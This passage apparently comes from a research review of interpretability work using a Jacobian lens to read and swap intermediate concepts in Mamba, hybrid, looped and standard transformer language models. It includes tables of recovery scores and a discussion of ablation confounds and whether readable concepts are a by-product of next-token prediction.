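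In Gemma 3 4B, "spiders" was the top J-lens token at layers 22 to 24 of 34 (L65–71), before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. That order makes sense for a prompt about an animal that spins webs, but one prompt isn't enough to show that the model has a band.

### Mamba's second store of information

Mamba models have no attention heads to fetch information from earlier tokens. Each block instead keeps a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at every token:

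$$s_t = A_t\,s_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the block's state at position $t$ and $x_t$ is its input. $A_t$ determines how much of the old state is kept, and $B_t$ determines what the current token adds. The block then computes its output from the new state and the input. A Mamba model can therefore hold a concept in its state even when the concept is missing from the residual stream.

To read the state, Wang and Reid use the usual J-lens procedure but take slopes with respect to $s_{\ell,t}$, the state of block $\ell$ at position $t$, instead of $h_{\ell,t}$. The resulting matrix, $J^s_\ell$, translates the state into the coordinates of the final residual stream. The ordinary J-lens uses the same coordinates, so the two translated vectors can be added. Their joint readout first scales both to length 1, so that the longer one doesn't dominate:

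$$r = \frac{J_\ell h_{\ell,t}}{\lVert J_\ell h_{\ell,t}\rVert} + \frac{J^s_\ell s_{\ell,t}}{\lVert J^s_\ell s_{\ell,t}\rVert}$$

The usual unembedding then turns $r$ into words. The researchers tested these readouts with the six-family recovery test, counting only ranks up to 100. Mamba-2 gave the following scores:

| Task family | Residual stream | State | Joint | State with coordinates scrambled |
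|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state beat the residual stream in all six families, though poetry scores were low everywhere. The scrambled version has as many coordinates as the state, so size alone can't explain the state's advantage. In the other Mamba models, the best state lens won in four or five families. In every Mamba model, adding the two translated vectors without rescaling them beat the residual stream in at least five families.

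In one example, the prompt was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". At block 28 of 64, "Seattle" stayed at the top of the state readings from "Needle" to the end. In the residual stream, it fell out of the top 100 at every block across the tokens "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. This shows that the state kept the concept, but not that the model needed it, since the answer depends on Washington rather than Seattle. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, by contrast, "May" became readable in the residual stream but never reached the state's top 100.

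The Mamba models' state also held more words from 80-word lists than Pythia's residual stream did. On average, 5.9 to 7.5 earlier words appeared among the top five tokens of at least one block in the three Mamba models tested, compared with 2.1 for Pythia. Pythia can also fetch earlier words through attention, so its lower count doesn't show that its memory is worse. The count also depends on how many blocks researchers read. Reading all 63 blocks instead of a subset raised Mamba-1's count from 0.3 to 7.5.

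### Readable concepts, unreliable swaps

Swaps worked much less well than readings. When Wang and Reid swapped intermediates in both the state and the residual stream, the new intermediate's answer appeared in only 6 or 7 of 90 two-hop trials in each Mamba model. This is partly because the models often answered the questions incorrectly even without an edit. Mamba-2 answered just 25 of the 90 correctly when unedited, and the swap worked on 5 of those 25.

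Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary transformer of similar size, is the control. Its J-lens beat the logit and tuned lenses in all six recovery families, but only 5 of 90 swaps worked. Nemotron-3.5 combines Mamba-2 blocks with attention. Its J-lens beat the logit lens in only one family, yet it had the highest number of successful swaps, 15 of 90. Good readings therefore don't predict successful edits across these models. Nemotron-3.5's joint readout is also incomplete because it leaves out what the attention layers store.

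The number of successes also depends on how the activation is edited. One method removes the activation's component along the source vector and adds the same amount along the target vector, instead of exchanging the two coordinates. With this method, successes rose to 31 of 90 in Nemotron and 9 of 90 in Pythia. Qwen3.6-27B's 47 successes also come from this method, so they shouldn't be compared with the lower figures from exchanges.

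A third edit, sign-guarded steering, always pushes the activation towards the target, even when its component along the source vector is negative. In a task where the model only has to name an item, this put the target among Mamba-2's top five outputs in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for exchanges. But making a model reason from a concept is evidently harder than making it name one. In two-hop questions, the model often output the new intermediate instead of the answer that follows from it. For example, after an edit from Einstein to Newton, the first-name question should give "Isaac", but all three Mamba models and Nemotron answered "Newton".

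Steering two places at once can also work less well than steering one. In Mamba-3, steering the state alone gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, while steering the state and the residual stream together gave it in none.

Wang and Reid edited a preset middle half of the blocks in every model, so none of these interventions locates a band. In their readings, however, recovery on multihop, multilingual and arithmetic prompts peaked at an earlier depth in the state than in the residual stream. A Mamba model may therefore need two depth profiles, one for the concepts in its state and one for those in its residual stream.

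### When one coordinate dominates

Wang and Reid also warn that a few very large coordinates can drive an ablation's effects. In the middle of Mamba-2, one of the 2,560 residual-stream coordinates is typically 128 times as large as the median coordinate. It accounts for 85% of the activation's squared length, averaged over the edited blocks. Mamba-3 has a similar coordinate, but Mamba-1 and Nemotron don't. In those two models, the largest coordinates account for about 20% of the squared length, and removing them preserves most answers.

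The same coordinate distorts Mamba-2's lens. Every J-lens vector is a weighted sum of the rows of $J_\ell$. If one row is much longer than the others, many tokens' vectors contain a large multiple of it, so unrelated words get nearly parallel vectors.

To separate the effect of concepts from the effect of large coordinates, the researchers compared several ablations on 37 questions that Mamba-2 normally answered correctly:

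| What they removed from the residual stream | Answers still correct |
|---|---|
| The dominant coordinate alone | 0 |
| Ten J-lens directions | 22 |
| Two sets of coordinates with matching variance | 22 and 26 |
| Ten J-lens directions, after setting the lens's dominant row to zero | 12 |

Without the correction, removing J-lens directions did about as much damage as removing coordinates with the same variance, so that ablation gives little reason to think the answers failed because the model had lost particular concepts. The corrected directions did more damage, but the correction also lowered recovery scores in three task families, so it doesn't simply make a better lens. Removing ten directions from the recurrent state left all 37 answers intact, even though concepts were most readable there.

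Random directions are a poor control for this problem. On average, ten random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions capture only about 0.4% of any one coordinate's squared length, so removing them would barely change a dominant coordinate. Ablations in Claude that rely on random controls need a similar check. Swaps are less vulnerable because they have to produce one particular answer, and general damage rarely produces it.

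### Layers that run more than once

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times, or 192 steps in total. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a core of four layers that repeats, and two closing layers. With 16 repetitions of the core, it takes 68 steps. A depth such as L50 is ambiguous in these models because it could mean halfway through one loop or halfway through the whole run.

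*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports a band in each of Ouro's loops. In the last loop, layers 24 to 40 of 48 averaged 22.3 active concept words each, compared with 16.6 in the other layers. On a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, the first loop's readings were "boots", "footwear" and "shoe", and the second loop's included "Italy".

Ouro is trained to predict the next token at the end of each loop. "Italy" doesn't survive this step in the form that the J-lens reads, so the next loop has to rebuild it. Swapping a concept in only one of loops 2 to 4 therefore worked less often (21% to 29% of trials) than swapping it in all three (38%). After a swap in loop 2 alone, later loops often restored the original answer from the prompt.

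Huginn has no fixed band. On a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at the end of repetition 4 ranked "Tokyo" first at repetitions 2 and 3, while a lens aimed at the end of the whole run ranked it first at repetitions 14 and 15. The repetitions where the concept was readable depended on the lens's target, although the concept was available throughout. When the researchers fitted a lens for every repetition, the number of readable concepts stayed roughly constant through most of the run. It had seemed to increase with depth when they used only four targets.

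Huginn adds an encoding of the prompt at the start of each of these repetitions. When the researchers cut off that input, the answer became unreadable within a single repetition, so the model must keep recomputing "Tokyo" rather than storing it passively.

The moving window is also a reason for caution about lens readings in ordinary transformers. Readings could fade in early layers because those layers are far from the lens's target, even if the concepts are already there. Moving the target is harder in an ordinary transformer because its training makes only the last layer's activations directly readable as words. The blended-country experiment is better evidence for a change near L38 because its main measure doesn't depend on a lens target.

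### Size and training

Larger models often do better on these tests, but the effect of size is hard to separate from the model's ability to answer the questions in the first place. With the same kind of edit, two-hop swaps worked in 47 of 90 trials in Qwen3.6-27B and 9 of 90 in Pythia-2.8B. Without any edit, Qwen answered 63% of the questions correctly and Pythia 21%. Some swaps in Pythia may fail just because the model hasn't learned the new answer.

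Larger models aren't always better at naming injected concepts. Ouro-2.6B named 31% of them, while Qwen3.6-27B, which is ten times larger, named none. The looped-transformer paper links Ouro's success to its training, which makes every loop predict tokens. Later experiments show that models without this training can also name injected concepts. When Wang and Reid injected concepts into the recurrent state, Mamba-3 named 49 of 101 and Nemotron named 93 of 99. The researchers helped these models by supplying the start of the answer, including the claim to have detected a thought.

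The J-space doesn't depend on training a model to be an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues got meaningful readings from a Claude model before assistant training, and the Pythia, Mamba and Ouro results also come from pretrained models. Later training can change details without changing the overall pattern. A version of Ouro trained on about 8.3 million reasoning examples gave mostly similar results, including the same 31% for injected concepts, but it switched more sharply between blended countries, with the width falling from 0.55 to 0.20.

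We don't yet know when the J-space appears during pretraining. Finding out would require fitting lenses to many checkpoints of one model and repeating both the readings and the swaps at each. The Olmo 3 7B lenses, which cover different points in training, would be a good place to start. If swaps suddenly began to work long after words became readable, that would suggest that models learn to use this format separately from learning to produce words.

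### A by-product of predicting text?

Pretraining gives a reason to expect words in the middle layers of so many models. It rewards a model for predicting tokens, so the last layer must produce output that the unembedding can turn into words. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so directions that favour particular words are likely to appear some layers before the last. The J-lens then selects directions by their average effect on the output. Yan and colleagues describe its readings as an expectation over the model's anticipated outputs.

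The looped models support this account, in which words become readable where training pushes the model to make them so. Ouro's training requires predictions at the ends of loops. There, the logit lens's top token matched the model's next token at 64% to 71% of positions, compared with 1% to 7% partway through a loop. Huginn's training varied the number of repetitions, so its output layers had to work with activations from many depths. Its activations gave the right next token at 15% to 25% of positions throughout the repeated layers.

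Ostrow and colleagues show that a J-lens can find useful directions even in two-layer transformers. They trained these models to predict tokens generated by three hidden variables, each of which moved around a ring of states. When they made some variables last longer than others, the lens ranked the variables by how long they lasted. It also ranked variables higher if their effect stayed the same from one position to the next. A two-layer network has no middle band, so the lens can pick out lasting, consistently used information without one.

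Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction the lens selects can account for any share of the variation in activations. The J-space's share of at most 10% in Claude therefore isn't evidence of a workspace with limited capacity. But they don't claim to have ruled out a workspace, and they tested only toy models.

Prediction training does more to explain why intermediate words are readable than why swapping them changes the answer. If "spider" were readable only because the model might say it later, replacing it with "ant" might not change the answer from 8 to 6. In Pythia, the lens recovers intermediate concepts well but swaps usually fail, so a concept can be readable without a swap working. Predicting text probably also rewards reasoning from intermediate concepts, but that would explain why models use these concepts and gives no reason to doubt that they do.

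Prediction training by itself also doesn't explain why Claude's MLP blocks respond strongly to dictionary features aligned with the J-space, or why a model settles on one of two blended countries at a particular depth. The switch between countries was sharp in Claude and Qwen3.6-27B but much more gradual in Pythia, with a width of 0.41.

Next-token training may not be the only source of this geometry. Murphy and Brostow found that J-space geometry in language models approximately matches that in vision models after a rotation, and they extended the result to video models. These findings concern how concepts are arranged relative to one another, not the depth at which they appear.

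Selectivity is the hardest result to explain as a by-product, because readable words alone do not explain why Claude would name French authors while continuing to write in Spanish. It is also the result that did not replicate in the small Qwen and Gemma models. Repeating the language swap on Qwen3.6-27B, once in the question alone and once throughout the passage, would show whether the effect depends on model size or on where researchers make the edit.
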